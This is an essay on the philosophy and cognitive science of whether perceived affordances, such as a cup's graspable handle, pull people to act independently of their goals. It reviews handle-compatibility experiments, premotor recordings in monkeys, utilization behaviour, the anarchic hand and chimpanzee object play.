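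These cases may not show that objects can invite action from people who care nothing for what is on offer. Sweet wrappers and burger advertisements are designed to attract people, and an observer can recognise this without feeling attracted, just as a sober person can tell that a bar is designed to look welcoming. If the vegetarian only recognises what the advertisement is for, there is no pull in the sense of a tendency to act. If he does feel some attraction, we would need to know whether he used to enjoy burgers.

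Mitchell uses the term "demands" for the experiences that do move people. Siegel (2014), in *Affordances and the Contents of Perception*, calls them "experienced mandates". On her account, as Mitchell reports it, they involve a strong feeling of solicitation and at least some motivation to do what the object solicits. Suppose two people hear the same music and it seems to both of them to invite dancing, but only one feels moved to dance. Siegel places the difference in how the music sounds to them. Both hear it as music "to be danced to", but the person who feels moved also hears this invitation as being answered. The motivation would then be part of what that person perceives, just as the rhythm is.

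Mitchell objects that someone can perceive all this without being moved. Watching a football match, he sees a player approach the ball in front of an open goal. He sees that the ball is to be kicked and that the player is answering this demand, but he feels no urge to kick anything, while the player, who perceives the same thing, does. One could reply that the player's experience also represents that the ball is to be kicked "by me". But then babies and animals could have such experiences only if they could represent themselves, which seems too much to require. It is also unclear that someone who sees that a tree is climbable thereby sees anything about themselves. One could instead say that the demand is being answered "by me", but an éclair does not seem able to look that way.

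Mitchell proposes instead that the motivation lies in the body. The diner sees the éclairs as to be eaten and also feels his body getting ready to reach for them. He notices a single overall feeling of being prepared, rather than separate changes in the muscles of his hand and arm. Because this preparation happens automatically, the éclairs seem to have authority over him. The preparation would also explain why resisting a demand is uncomfortable but passing up a mere opportunity is not, because someone who resists has to hold back a movement that the body has already begun to prepare.

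Rietveld and others who deny that perception represents the world would simplify this. They think a solicitation is just an affordance that gets the body ready, and everything else is a mere opportunity. On this view, no invitation would leave people unmoved. Mitchell replies that invitations that leave people unmoved are intuitively familiar. They are, but this reply is weaker than it seems because people may merely be recognising an attempt to attract them.

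The two sides disagree about what a demand consists of, but neither gives an example of a demand on someone with no prior stake in the matter. In Mitchell's example, a telephone demands an answer from a man expecting an important call. The drill instructor's orders have authority over a recruit who has joined the Marine Corps, whereas a child's demand for a toy leaves its parent unmoved. Mitchell also accepts that a chess position would not call for a defensive move from someone who lacked the relevant skills and concerns.

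In *Perceptual Guidance*, Watzl (2014) comes closer to saying that objects motivate people independently of their goals. He claims that some perceptual experiences motivate without help from any other motivational state. In one of his examples, a piece of chocolate cake on the counter looks appealing every time it comes into view, although the person is not hungry and ate too much cake the night before. In others, an explosion outside the window draws the attention of someone who wants to keep working, and music makes someone want to dance where dancing would be inappropriate. Watzl attributes the motivation to the experience, not to the cake, so he does not think cakes have to literally make demands.

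Watzl rejects the obvious reply that the person sees the cake and, separately, feels an urge to eat it, because people know immediately which sense is moving them. If the cake looks delicious but is so soft under the fork that it repels you, you feel two opposing tendencies and know at once that one comes from sight and the other from touch. If the urge to eat were a separate state caused by sight, you would have to be aware of the causal process to know this. But the process is fast and automatic, and people often can't tell which features of an object make it attractive. Noticing that the urge disappears when you close your eyes wouldn't explain the knowledge either, because someone hallucinating a cake might still see it with closed eyes and would still know that the attraction was visual.

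This is a good argument that the attraction is part of seeing the cake, but it doesn't show that the person would see the cake that way if they didn't like cake. What someone likes could affect how food looks to them, so the attraction could be visual and still depend on a desire. Watzl's person isn't hungry, so the attraction doesn't depend on hunger. But they ate too much cake last night, so they presumably like it.

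### The affordance model

Defenders of the *affordance model of perceptual motivation* begin with itches, pains and salience (the way a bright light or a loud noise stands out) rather than food, because in these cases the tendency to act seems not to depend on anything else the person wants or believes. An itch makes us want to scratch, a pain in the hand makes us want to pull the hand away, and a flash makes us want to look.

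They hold that any theory of these experiences has to meet three conditions. The first is direct force, which means that the experience has to motivate the action without help from other beliefs and desires. Someone with an itch feels like scratching even if they know that scratching will make it worse. The itch may also motivate them to apply an ointment, but only if they want relief and believe that the ointment will provide it, and they will no longer feel like applying it if they find out that they are allergic to it. The second condition is that the experience must not compel the action, since people can leave an itch alone. The third is that the experience can lead to the action without an intention, as when someone who has been trying not to scratch gets distracted and finds that they are scratching.

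The defenders use these conditions to reject five other accounts, which are easiest to compare for an itch.

| Account | Why an itch motivates scratching | The defenders' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The itch represents an unpleasant sensation at a certain place | This would move only someone who wanted to be rid of the sensation and thought that scratching would help |
| Conative | The itch triggers a desire for relief, or a desire to scratch | The itch seems to motivate scratching in its own right, whatever desires come with it |
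| Reflexive | The itch sets off scratching as an approaching object sets off a blink | Nobody can help blinking, but people can refrain from scratching |
| Imperativist | The itch has the content of a command, "Scratch here!" | A command produces action only if someone decides to obey it, and people scratch without deciding to |
| Dual-content | The itch both describes the skin and commands scratching | The objection to commands still applies, and this is a lot of content for a simple sensation |

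The conative account matters most here because it traces the pull to a desire. In its better version, an itch automatically triggers a desire to scratch, with no need for a belief about relief. Opponents of the account reply with a hypothetical person who has used ointment for so long that every itch automatically triggers a desire to apply it as well as a desire to scratch. The two desires are alike, but the itch would still call for scratching in a way that it doesn't call for ointment, so they argue that the desire can't be the whole source of the motivation.

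Intuitions that the desire to scratch would feel different from the desire to apply ointment are hard to assess, and a simpler explanation of the difference is that scratching works within a second and gives pleasure, whereas ointment takes minutes. Two desires can both be automatic and still differ in strength, urgency and origin. The itch would also trigger a new desire each time, so even if the conative account is correct, the person need not have wanted to scratch before the itch began. In that limited sense, the pull could still be independent of earlier goals.

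Critics of imperativism, the view that itches and pains are commands, had already pointed out that a sergeant's order moves only someone who wants to do what the sergeant says. Watzl has replied that a command needs this support only when it comes from somebody else, not when it is part of one's own experience. The affordance model's defenders rely on a different objection. As pain gets worse, the urge to pull one's hand away gets stronger until it is irresistible, and there seems to be no point at which one kind of mental process replaces another. A command, however forceful, leaves the hearer free to disobey. An imperativist could say that people form the intention to obey absent-mindedly, or that severe pain forces them to form it. The defenders don't rule this out, but they put the burden of proof on the imperativist because we naturally say "I didn't intend to do that", which is weak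 evidence about how intentions work.

Acting without an intention is also different from acting without a goal. An experienced driver changes gear to get home, without forming an intention to change gear. The argument for independence from goals therefore depends mostly on the first condition and little on the third.

The defenders themselves propose that perceiving certain affordances automatically starts the action. An itch affords scratching, and perceiving it begins the motor preparation for scratching. The start is obligatory, as in a reflex, but the person can usually suppress the rest. The preparation is usually too weak to notice, but when it is strong enough to feel, the person experiences it as an urge. The model also explains absent-minded scratching, since a distracted person stops suppressing the movement. It explains why severe pain is irresistible, since strong enough preparation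 can't be suppressed.

It is less clear why motor preparation should motivate anyone. The defenders compare it to standing in a crowd that is pushing you forward. You may see no reason to move, but staying where you are takes effort, and this motivates you to let the crowd carry you. But someone who wants to stay put and lets the crowd carry them is saving effort, and wanting to save effort is a desire. The defenders also say that a doctor's reflex hammer doesn't motivate the patient to move their leg. So they need the early stages of scratching to be more like an urge than a push from outside, but the crowd comparison makes them seem more like a push.

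### Teacups in a museum

The model's defenders themselves raise the most important objection to it, which is that seeing that a cup is graspable isn't enough to make someone feel moved to grasp it. Someone clearing the table after dinner sees the cups as graspable and feels moved to grasp them. The same person may see that the teacups on a museum shelf are graspable too, but feel no inclination to pick one up, because they don't have the goal of clearing up. Sometimes people feel no such inclination because they aren't already engaged in a relevant course of action, rather than because they lack a goal. Siegel also regards such engagement as important.

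Their first answer is that a goal may be necessary for the pull without being part of it. The goal of clearing the table allows the sight of a cup to start a grasping movement, but the motivation comes from the start of the movement, not from the goal. Similarly, a desire to visit Lisbon may depend on the belief that Lisbon is beautiful, but the desire, not the belief, motivates the trip.

This answer may save the claim that motor preparation does the motivating, but not the claim that the pull is independent of goals. If someone feels drawn to cups only when clearing a table, their goal explains why they feel drawn, whatever the feeling consists of. Watzl's view has the same limitation. An experience can motivate "by itself", in the sense that no separate desire is part of it, even if the person would not have had the experience without a certain desire.

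The defenders admit that this answer fits poorly with the way itches and pains seem to work, so they offer a second answer, that only some automatic preparation depends on the person's goals and other background conditions. A teacup triggers a grasping response only if the right mental states are in place, but an itch triggers a scratching response regardless. They say that this independence distinguishes itches, pains and salience from other cases of automatic preparation.

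So the philosophers who argue most directly that perceived affordances motivate people do not claim that ordinary objects do this regardless of people's goals. The clerk's label-maker is much more like a teacup than an itch. If the philosophers' second answer is right, the clerk should feel drawn to use the label-maker only when some goal or activity makes labelling relevant.

### Itches, pains and sudden noises

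The exceptions still matter, because one real case of an independent pull would show that such pulls are possible. All three can clearly be independent of the task in hand. A patient who wants a blood test holds out an arm and still feels like pulling it away when the needle goes in. But the patient also has a standing aversion to pain, which wanting the test doesn't remove. To show that the urge is independent of standing desires, we would need someone who doesn't mind pain but still feels it.

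Patients with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, report feeling pain but make little effort to avoid it and may even smile at it. Colin Klein, who holds that pains are commands, concedes that a pain motivates only under certain background conditions, which almost everyone meets but these patients don't. He thinks they have lost the ordinary concern for their own bodies. If so, pain motivates people only because of something they care about, and we overlook this only because nearly everyone cares about it. Others think that these patients no longer feel the unpleasantness of pain. In that case they don't have the full experience, and we can't learn from their condition whether the full experience would move someone who was indifferent to their body.

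The evidence about salience is mixed. Watzl notes that what captures attention often depends on a person's task, earlier experience, interests and rewards. In an experiment he cites, Charles Folk, Roger Remington and James Johnston (1992) had people search for a target that had either a distinctive colour or a sudden onset. An irrelevant cue shown just before the target drew attention if it had the feature people were searching for, but not if it had the other one. Psychologists disagree about whether all attention capture depends on what people are looking for. An explosion would probably capture attention regardless, so some salience is probably independent of the current task. It is much harder to establish whether it is also independent of a general disposition to watch for danger.

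Itching is the best of the three cases. A person with eczema may believe that scratching will make the itch worse and sincerely want not to scratch, yet still feel the urge. But they usually believe the itch will be worse later, and they know from experience, probably thousands of times over, that scratching brings relief now. The urge therefore doesn't show independence from past reward. More helpful evidence on this point comes from the early twentieth century, when the physiologist Charles Sherrington found that a dog whose spinal cord had been cut still made scratching movements when something irritated its flank. The severed part of the cord presumably had no desires. But these movements are a reflex, which the affordance model distinguishes from motivation, so they show at most that the mechanism for scratching can start without a desire.

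Even if an itch motivates independently of everything the person wants, it may not be an example of a perceived possibility doing so. A forearm is just as scratchable before it itches, and a person can notice this without feeling an urge to scratch. The itch adds an unpleasant sensation but no new possible movement. Similarly, we can withdraw a hand from a cool table as easily as from a hot one, and we can attend to any object in view. If one replies that the itch does afford a new action, because nobody can relieve an itch that isn't there, then the description of the action includes the person's interest in relief, and the pull is no longer independent of that interest.

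Seeing a cup or a label-maker usually involves no discomfort, so if a cup produced a pull in someone with no use for it, the perceived possibility would be a much more plausible cause. The affordance model's defenders say that the museum visitor's grasping movement does not start, or does not start strongly enough for the visitor to feel it. The second alternative allows for weak motor preparation that the visitor wouldn't notice, which Tucker and Ellis's reaction times with the teapot may reflect.

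## Does seeing an object start the action of using it?

The suggestion that a museum visitor's hand might get slightly ready to grasp a teacup, without the visitor noticing, fits a nineteenth-century theory. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James claimed that "every representation of a movement awakens in some degree the actual movement". The physiologist William Carpenter had called this *ideomotor action* and treated it as a curiosity, but James thought that all voluntary movement works this way. In his view, thinking of an act is enough to produce it unless another idea in the mind prevents it, and we need an explicit decision only to overcome that opposing idea.

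James gave everyday examples. While talking to someone, he would notice a pin on the floor and pick it up without interrupting the conversation. After dinner, he would find himself eating nuts and raisins. On a freezing morning, a person may lie in bed for an hour, failing to get up, and then discover that they have got up. James thought this happens when the person briefly forgets the cold, so nothing opposes the thought of getting up.

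James claims that a movement begins even when another idea blocks it. Without this claim, his theory would be untestable, because he could explain any idea that led to no action by supposing that another idea had blocked it. He quotes the philosopher Hermann Lotze, who had observed that people watching a billiard ball make slight arm movements. An experimenter can therefore test the theory by looking for the beginnings of movement in a person who is sitting still.

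James's examples support only part of the theory. The conversation gave him no reason to pick up the pin, so the pull was independent of his current task. But he presumably preferred a tidy floor and liked raisins, and the person in bed had been wanting to get up for an hour. The theory also concerns the idea of a movement, whereas someone can see a cup without thinking of any movement. Modern experiments test whether seeing the object is enough to start the action.

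### Handles that point left or right

Tucker and Ellis (1998), in *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, challenged the assumption that planning a movement begins with an intention to act. In one experiment, people pressed a key with their left or right hand to report whether a photographed object, such as a teapot, was upright or upside down. They responded faster when the object's handle was on the same side as the responding hand, even though the handle's direction was irrelevant to the correct answer.

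In another experiment, participants responded to photographs of objects by turning the wrist clockwise or anticlockwise. Grasping each object would require turning the wrist in one of these directions. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the actions it makes possible. On their view, an intention acts on movements that the brain has already begun to prepare.

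This readiness is independent of the participants' task, though a lifetime of gripping handles may explain it. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, because gripping the object would tell the participants nothing they wanted to know. A standing desire for an object such as a teapot is also unlikely in people sitting at a keyboard.

Even if the conclusion is right, the participants were preparing to grip the object, not to use it. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use* separates the two and points out that Tucker and Ellis did not at first specify which they meant. In later work, they said that the effect fitted grasping far better than use. Being ready to grip a teapot's handle prepares someone equally to pour tea or to put the teapot away. The same article calls it an assumption that seeing an object automatically activates its use, and says that this assumption has led to many interesting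 findings but that researchers have made much less effort to test it.

### A grip or an arrow?

People press a right-hand key faster when the thing they respond to appears on the right, even if its position is irrelevant to the task. This Simon effect, known since the 1960s, occurs even with plain shapes that nobody would try to pick up. Robert Proctor and James Miles argued in 2014 that the same kind of spatial correspondence can explain the results with handles without assuming that grasping is involved. On their view, a handle that sticks out to the right favors a right-hand response much as an arrow pointing right would.

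One way to separate the explanations is to have people press both keys with the same hand. The keys are still on the left and the right, so an arrow should still help, but readiness to grip with the right hand can't favour one finger of that hand over another. According to Bub and Masson (2010), Tucker and Ellis found no handle effect when people used the index and middle fingers of one hand, which favours the grasping explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the keys are closer together when one hand presses both, which may weaken the sense that one is on the left and the other on the right.

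Another way is to remove left and right from the task. In *Micro-affordance*, Ellis and Tucker had people look at a real object while a sound told them whether to make a power grip, with the whole hand, or a precision grip, with finger and thumb. They responded faster when the sound called for the grip they would have used to pick up the object. A sceptic can still reply that people classify both the object and the grip as large or small, and respond faster when these labels match, without preparing to grasp anything. This reply is less natural than the one about arrows, but the design does not rule it out.

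Several laboratories failed to find the handle effect. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (Azaad, Laham and Shields, 2019) therefore combined 88 independent estimates from 2,359 people and found an average effect of 0.106, which is small but clearly different from zero. If this figure is in standard deviations, as is usual, and response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a matching handle speeds responses by about 11 milliseconds.

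An effect of that size is easy to miss. Estimates in the meta-analysis came from about 27 people on average. If people's response times with matching and non-matching handles have a correlation of 0.9, an experiment would need about 140 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Unsurprisingly, then, *Corrigendum* (Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2021) lists a series of tests that found no effect or a reversed one, including one in which 54 people judged the colour of beer mugs and teapots. *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances* reports no effect in 68 people, whether they judged which way up an object was or whether it was red or green. On the same assumptions, an experiment with 68 people would miss an effect of average size about half the time.

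The researchers then showed objects above or below the centre of the visual field to another 68 people, who judged which way up the objects were. They found a handle effect only below the centre, where people do most things with their hands. If the handle worked like an arrow, it should have the same effect in both places, so this result favours the grasping explanation. But a significant effect in one place and not in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference, and the researchers want to know what part eye movements play.

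### Does the effect depend on what people are judging?

In 2006, Steven Tipper and colleagues showed people pictures of door handles and asked some of them to judge the shape and others the colour. The direction of the handle affected judgements of shape but not of colour. They inferred that seeing an object prepares a grip only when the viewer is attending to a property that matters for gripping, such as shape.

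If they are right, the preparation is only partly independent of the task. The task does not supply a motive, since judging the shape of a door handle gives nobody a reason to turn it. But it directs attention to the features that set off the preparation, and people with a different task do not prepare the grip. A museum visitor studying the glaze on a teacup might then not be ready to grasp it, even unconsciously.

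Cho and Proctor (2013), in *Object-based correspondence effects for action-relevant and surface-property judgments with keypress responses*, contrasted this account with a spatial one that doesn't involve grasping. People can easily attend to colour alone, but they may find it much harder to judge a shape without also noticing which way it points. If so, the handle acts as a directional cue in the shape task but not in the colour task. Cho and Proctor argue that their results support the spatial account. Scerrati and colleagues' list includes a test by Cho and Proctor in which 40 people judged door handles and the usual effect did not appear.

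Lien, Jardin and Proctor (2013) asked people whether an object was a kitchen utensil or a tool, and found that the direction of its handle did not affect response times. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that seeing an object starts the action of using it, because people can hardly decide whether something is a kitchen utensil without thinking about what it is used for.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Exploring the Role of Action Consequences in the Handle-Response Compatibility Effect* describes experiments in which people judged whether objects were plastic or metal. Some saw teapots and spoutless pitchers, which people use by pouring to the side. Others saw objects such as cups, which people use by lifting. The handle effect depended on whether using the object would have consequences off to one side. A visible spout could itself point to one side, as a handle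 does, but a spoutless pitcher has no such feature, so knowledge of how people use pitchers may play some part.

Ran Littman and Eyal Kalanthroff describe this as *task conflict*, in which the experimenter sets one task and the object suggests another. If a graspable object does set up a competing task, it should slow people down compared with an object that suggests no action, even when its handle is on the helpful side, whereas an arrow on that side should only help. This slowing would be stronger evidence of a pull than the usual difference between matching and non-matching handles, though it would still reflect motor preparation and need not involve an urge.

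### How many actions does the brain prepare at once?

Response-time experiments can show only that one movement was easier to make than another. In his *affordance competition hypothesis*, Paul Cisek goes further and proposes how the brain handles the possible actions in view. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* describes the traditional account, in which the brain first builds a picture of the world, then decides what to do, and then plans the movement. Cisek holds that these steps overlap. Seeing several things within reach starts the preparation of several movements at once, and these movements compete. Information about rules, rewards and needs strengthens some and weakens others until one wins.

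The main evidence came from an experiment by Cisek and John Kalaska (2005), who recorded from neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex of monkeys, a brain area that helps to prepare arm movements. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes the experiment. A monkey saw two marks in opposite directions, either of which might be the target of its reach. After a delay, a signal with no location of its own showed which mark was correct. Soon after the marks appeared, and before the signal, the recorded activity indicated both directions. After the signal, activity for the correct direction became stronger and activity for the other died away.

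Other recordings fit this pattern. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* mentions neurons in the parietal cortex that seem to represent several types of grip at once. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* cites experiments in which monkeys seemed to prepare two movements before they knew which they would need. The movements were either two reaches under two different rules or an eye movement and a reach.

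Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, think that some of this evidence may be an effect of averaging. The earlier researchers had recorded from one neuron at a time and averaged its activity over many trials, which assumes that the same thing happened on each. Suppose instead that a monkey prepares only one reach at a time but usually starts with the same one. On 88 per cent of trials with a left and a right target it plans to go right, and changes the plan if it then gets the signal to go left. One neuron fires 20 times a second while the monkey plans to go right and 4 times a second while it plans to go left. The monkey doesn't know in advance which signal is coming, so before either signal the neuron fires on average 0.88 × 20 + 0.12 × 4 ≈ 18 times a second. The averages then make it look as if the monkey was preparing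 a rightward reach even on the trials in which it went left, alongside the leftward one. (The firing rates are invented, but the 88 per cent comes from one of the recording sessions.)

Cisek and Kalaska checked whether guessing could explain their result. Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey that guesses and found that the check works only if the monkey favours neither target. When the simulated monkey strongly favoured one target, the check wrongly indicated two plans.

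To avoid averaging, the researchers recorded from more than a hundred neurons at once in each of two monkeys. From the combined activity on trials with a single target, they learned to tell the direction of the planned reach 97 or 98 per cent of the time. When they simulated a brain that represents both reaches on trials with two targets, between 84 and 87 per cent of the activity crossed a threshold they used as a sign of double planning. In the real recordings from two-target trials, only 6 per cent did in one monkey and 3 per cent in the other, compared with 3 and 1 per cent when there was a single target.

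Dekleva and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. Their monkeys had nothing to memorise and were under little time pressure, so planning one reach and switching later may have been good enough, and monkeys with much longer training on two targets may learn to plan both. There is also evidence that people plan in parallel. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements*, Gallivan, Barton and colleagues (2015) had people wait for a cue before reaching for one of two targets, and found that the reach shared features with the movement that the other target would have required. They argue that this could happen only if people had already specified both movements. Alternatively, people may first prepare one compromise movement, parts of which remain in the reach they make after the cue.

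*Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* argues against single-plan theories on the grounds that people start moving later when they aim between two targets, however likely each target is. Averaging over trials cannot explain this delay, and parallel planning in humans remains plausible.

Whether a monkey plans one reach or two matters less for the question of goals, however. Both of Dekleva and colleagues' monkeys had learned to reach for targets in return for water or juice. Every target was a possible source of reward, so preparing to reach for it was a sensible way to do the task. The recordings are therefore no evidence that seeing a target motivates a monkey independently of the task, let alone independently of its standing desires or past rewards. To show that, a researcher would have to find the same preparation for something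 within reach that the monkey had no reason to touch.

The monkeys reached for the wrong target on 16 per cent of trials in one case and 27 per cent in the other, even though a signal had just shown them the right one. In over 90 per cent of these errors, the monkey either kept to its first plan throughout or switched to the correct plan and then went back. So a monkey could carry out an action it had begun to prepare despite clear information that the reward was elsewhere. Preparing the action seems in itself to have drawn the monkey towards doing it, although the monkey had begun preparing in order to get juice.

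The brain also probably could not prepare every action it perceives to be possible. Declerck (2015), in *How we remember what we can do*, argues that we are aware of a huge number of possible actions at any moment, most of them unrelated to what we are doing, and that the brain could not simulate them all. He suggests that we can see directly that something is within reach, for example from its distance. If so, people can perceive an affordance without preparing any movement, and something must select which of the affordances in view set off preparation, which could well be the person's goals.

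### Patients who use what is in front of them

The preparation that these experiments detect almost never becomes an action in healthy people. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients in whom it seemed to. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) review his and his successors' work in *Utilization Behavior*. Lhermitte showed each patient a useful object, such as a glass, and brought it within reach of one of the patient's hands. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes took it and used it. He assumed that a healthy person would ask what they were supposed to do. The patients saw no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and said that they had wanted to do what they did.

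Lhermitte explained utilization behaviour as the release of actions that the frontal lobes normally hold in check. In his account, the parietal lobes, further back in the brain, start these actions in response to objects. The anatomy is more complicated, since doctors have also seen the behaviour after damage to the thalamus or the caudate nucleus, deep inside the brain. Later researchers have looked for a balance within the frontal lobes, between an outer part that responds to the surroundings and a part near the midline that supports actions a person starts on their own.

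Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) saw a problem with Lhermitte's method. An examiner who puts a glass into a patient's hand may well want the patient to do something with it. They called the resulting behaviour *induced* and devised a test for *incidental* use. The examiner gives the patient another task and places an object to one side of the desk, so that nothing suggests the patient should use it. They also distinguished toying with an object from carrying out a coherent activity with it. Toying may be a form of exploration, so coherent use is better evidence that an object prompts action independently of curiosity, at least when the object is familiar.

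Incidental use is at least independent of the current task, but induced use may not be, because the patient may think that using the object is the task.

### The supervisory system

Shallice and colleagues explained the behaviour with a model that Shallice had developed with Donald Norman. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* recounts that Norman was interested in slips of action, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday morning and arriving at the office, while Shallice wanted to understand patients with frontal damage. Their model assumes that people have a *schema*, something like a program, for every well-practised action. The sight of scissors activates the schema for cutting. Active schemas inhibit one another, and in routine situations the most active one takes control. When no schema is clearly the most active, or the situation requires an unusual action, a *supervisory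 attentional system*, which depends mainly on the frontal lobes, adds activation or inhibition.

If damage disables the supervisory system, schemas still compete, and the patient tends to use the object with the strongest trigger. Iaccarino and colleagues infer that a patient busy with another task should usually leave nearby objects alone, because the schema for that task suppresses the rest. The model therefore predicts that incidental use can occur but will be less common than use by an idle patient.

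On this model, the pull exists in everyone, and the patients lack only the means to suppress it. Everyday slips make this plausible. *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* mentions people who repeatedly press a light switch even though they know the bulb needs replacing, and notes that frontal lobe damage makes such slips much more frequent. But schemas come from practice, and a person who had never seen scissors would have no schema for them to trigger. So even if the model is correct, the pull it describes depends on an agent's history.

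If the supervisory system normally suppresses the preparation that an object sets off, then keeping the system busy should make the handle effect larger. This prediction of the model has fared badly. In *The role of executive control in the activation of manual affordances*, Dagaev, Shtyrov and Myachykov (2016) had people count backwards while they responded to pictures of objects, and the effect reversed. A different second task, modelled on the Stroop test (in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour), eliminated the effect. Dagaev and colleagues think that the preparation inhibits itself. Counting backwards may not occupy the part of the supervisory system that deals with objects, so the model could survive, although nobody who held the simple version would have predicted a reversal.

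Jérémy Besnard and colleagues found that frontal patients who used objects in front of them or imitated what they saw did about as well on tests of executive control as frontal patients who did not, except that their times on the Stroop test differed. This is a further difficulty for the view that a general failure of supervision causes the behaviour, because the tests should have detected such a failure, though they may measure the wrong kind of control.

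### A pull, or an attempt to please the examiner?

Besnard and colleagues proposed instead that the behaviour arises from the interaction between patient and examiner. On their social hypothesis, patients misjudge what the examiner intends. In 2011 they tested 60 people with brain damage, 30 of whom had frontal damage, using three methods. In the one new method, while the patient described an everyday activity aloud, the examiner suddenly uncovered objects that might or might not belong to that activity.

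| Method | Could the patient take it as a request? | Frontal patients who used the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Induced: the examiner offers the object | Easily | 3 of 30 |
| Incidental: the object lies to one side during another task | Less easily | 0 of 30 |
| Verbal: the examiner uncovers objects while the patient describes an activity | Fairly easily | 12 of 30 |

These numbers fit the social hypothesis, since use disappeared when the situation suggested it least. They also fit a version of James's theory. A patient describing how to make coffee already has the idea of the movements, and seeing a coffee pot adds to it. Besnard and colleagues call this a double activation. This explanation would be less plausible if patients used objects unrelated to what they were describing just as often. The result for incidental use is also uncertain, because finding no cases among 30 people is compatible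 with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

Some of Lhermitte's observations also suggest that patients were obeying him, or at least that their beliefs about the situation influenced what they did. When he told two patients that his home was a museum, they began to inspect the furniture and comment on the pictures, though the pictures had been just as visible before. Iaccarino and colleagues use responsiveness to the examiner in diagnosis. If a patient can't stop handling an object despite the examiner's efforts, they suspect a grasp reflex rather than utilization behaviour.

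The strongest evidence against obedience as the explanation comes from *frontotemporal dementia*, a degenerative disease that damages the frontal and temporal lobes. Amitabha Ghosh and colleagues observed incidental use, in which patients use objects during other activities without being offered them, in 66 per cent of patients with the form of the disease that mainly affects behaviour. They observed no utilization behaviour in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Earlier researchers had found none in either disease. Iaccarino and colleagues suggest that the patients differed in age and severity of illness, but the gap is so large that the researchers may also have counted different behaviours.

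Induced use is therefore weak evidence of a pull, because a patient who wants to do what the examiner wants has a goal that explains it. Incidental use is harder to explain this way and probably reflects a pull independent of the current task. Together with the patients who eat an apple whether or not they are hungry, it suggests that the pull is independent of at least some desires. This does not establish that healthy people have the same pull, as they would if brain damage merely released it. Brain damage can produce new behaviour as well as uncover old behaviour, and a saving of perhaps 11 milliseconds on a key press is weak evidence that healthy volunteers share the pull seen in a patient who drinks from every glass in reach.

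The patients' history also seems to matter. Archibald and colleagues found that utilization behaviour in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder depended on how familiar the object was, as well as how visible. One adult patient, a former teacher, began to teach his doctors as if they were his pupils when they brought him into a lecture room with a board and pens. A man who had never taught would probably have done something else with the board and pens.

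The case of a man known as F.K. raises doubt about whether the object alone is responsible. After testing him, Balani and colleagues concluded that he behaved as he did because he failed to give the task's goals priority over other information he was holding in mind, and failed to stop a response once that information had activated it. So a patient may use an object because something else recently brought it to mind, not simply because it is in view.

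### The anarchic hand

Patients with utilization behaviour say that they wanted to do what they did. They may have acted on a desire that began when they saw the object, or they may have inferred the desire afterwards from their own behaviour. Chris Frith and colleagues give a reason to doubt these reports. They argue that people feel an action is intentional when it matches the goal they had in mind. These patients have lost awareness of their goals, so they would notice no mismatch and the action would feel intentional.

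Patients with an *anarchic hand*, a condition that can also follow damage to the frontal lobes, report the opposite. They say that one arm moves by itself. The hand can carry out complex movements, and the patient may try to stop it with the other hand. Iaccarino and colleagues use this difference in diagnosis, ruling out utilization behaviour if a patient says that they did not want to make the movement.

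The two conditions may nevertheless have a common mechanism. Boccardi and colleagues described a patient, C.U., who showed utilization behaviour after a stroke damaged the supplementary motor area on both sides. This area, near the midline of the frontal lobes, helps to restrain actions, while the neighbouring premotor cortex responds to triggers in the surroundings. They regarded C.U.'s condition as a double anarchic hand. On this view, damage on one side removes the restraint on one hand. The patient can still use the other hand as they intend, and objects to what the unrestrained hand does. After damage on both sides, neither hand is under full control, and the patient may have no clear intention for the movements to contradict.

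The anarchic hand is the better evidence that an action can start independently of what a person wants. The patient disowns the movement and tries to prevent it, so neither a desire to please the examiner nor a liking for the object can explain it. One could still attribute a goal to whatever part of the brain controls the hand, but it would not be the person's goal in any ordinary sense.

Past reward may still explain actions that a person does not want to perform. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman who was dismayed to see her left hand take fish bones from the leftovers at dinner and put them into her mouth. She did not want to eat the bones, and they had presumably never given her any pleasure, but her hand had been carrying food from plates to her mouth all her life.

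## Do people and animals use things merely because they are there?

Healthy chimpanzees, monkeys and people also use things they have no apparent need for. Brain damage can't explain this, but other factors might. Many of the animals and people studied had little else to do. Often they didn't know exactly what would happen when they used the object, or a researcher had just given it to them.

### Sticks, boxes and puzzles

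In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee called Sultan fit one stick into another and rake in a banana that neither stick could reach alone. Köhler took this as a sign of insight into means and ends. Paul Schiller later gave chimpanzees similar sticks and boxes when there was no food to reach, and reported in 1952 that many of them joined the sticks anyway. They also dragged and stacked boxes, climbed up and jumped. Schiller concluded that chimpanzees have a natural repertoire of ways to handle objects, which they draw on when trying to reach a banana.

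Hunger doesn't explain this play. Curiosity and boredom might, since there is little to do in a laboratory cage and new objects are interesting. But boredom explains only why a chimpanzee does something, not why it pokes with sticks and climbs on boxes. The objects determined the form of the activity, even if they didn't motivate it. The same could be true of the clerk with the label-maker, who may have been bored and might have punched holes instead if the manager had brought a hole punch.

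Harry Harlow and colleagues (1950) put mechanical puzzles in the cages of rhesus monkeys. To open one, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp, and there was nothing inside. Within two weeks the monkeys opened the puzzles quickly and with few mistakes. When the researchers added food, the monkeys made more mistakes. In a later experiment, Harlow kept resetting a harder puzzle for ten hours, and two monkeys continued to work at it, though less eagerly as the day went on.

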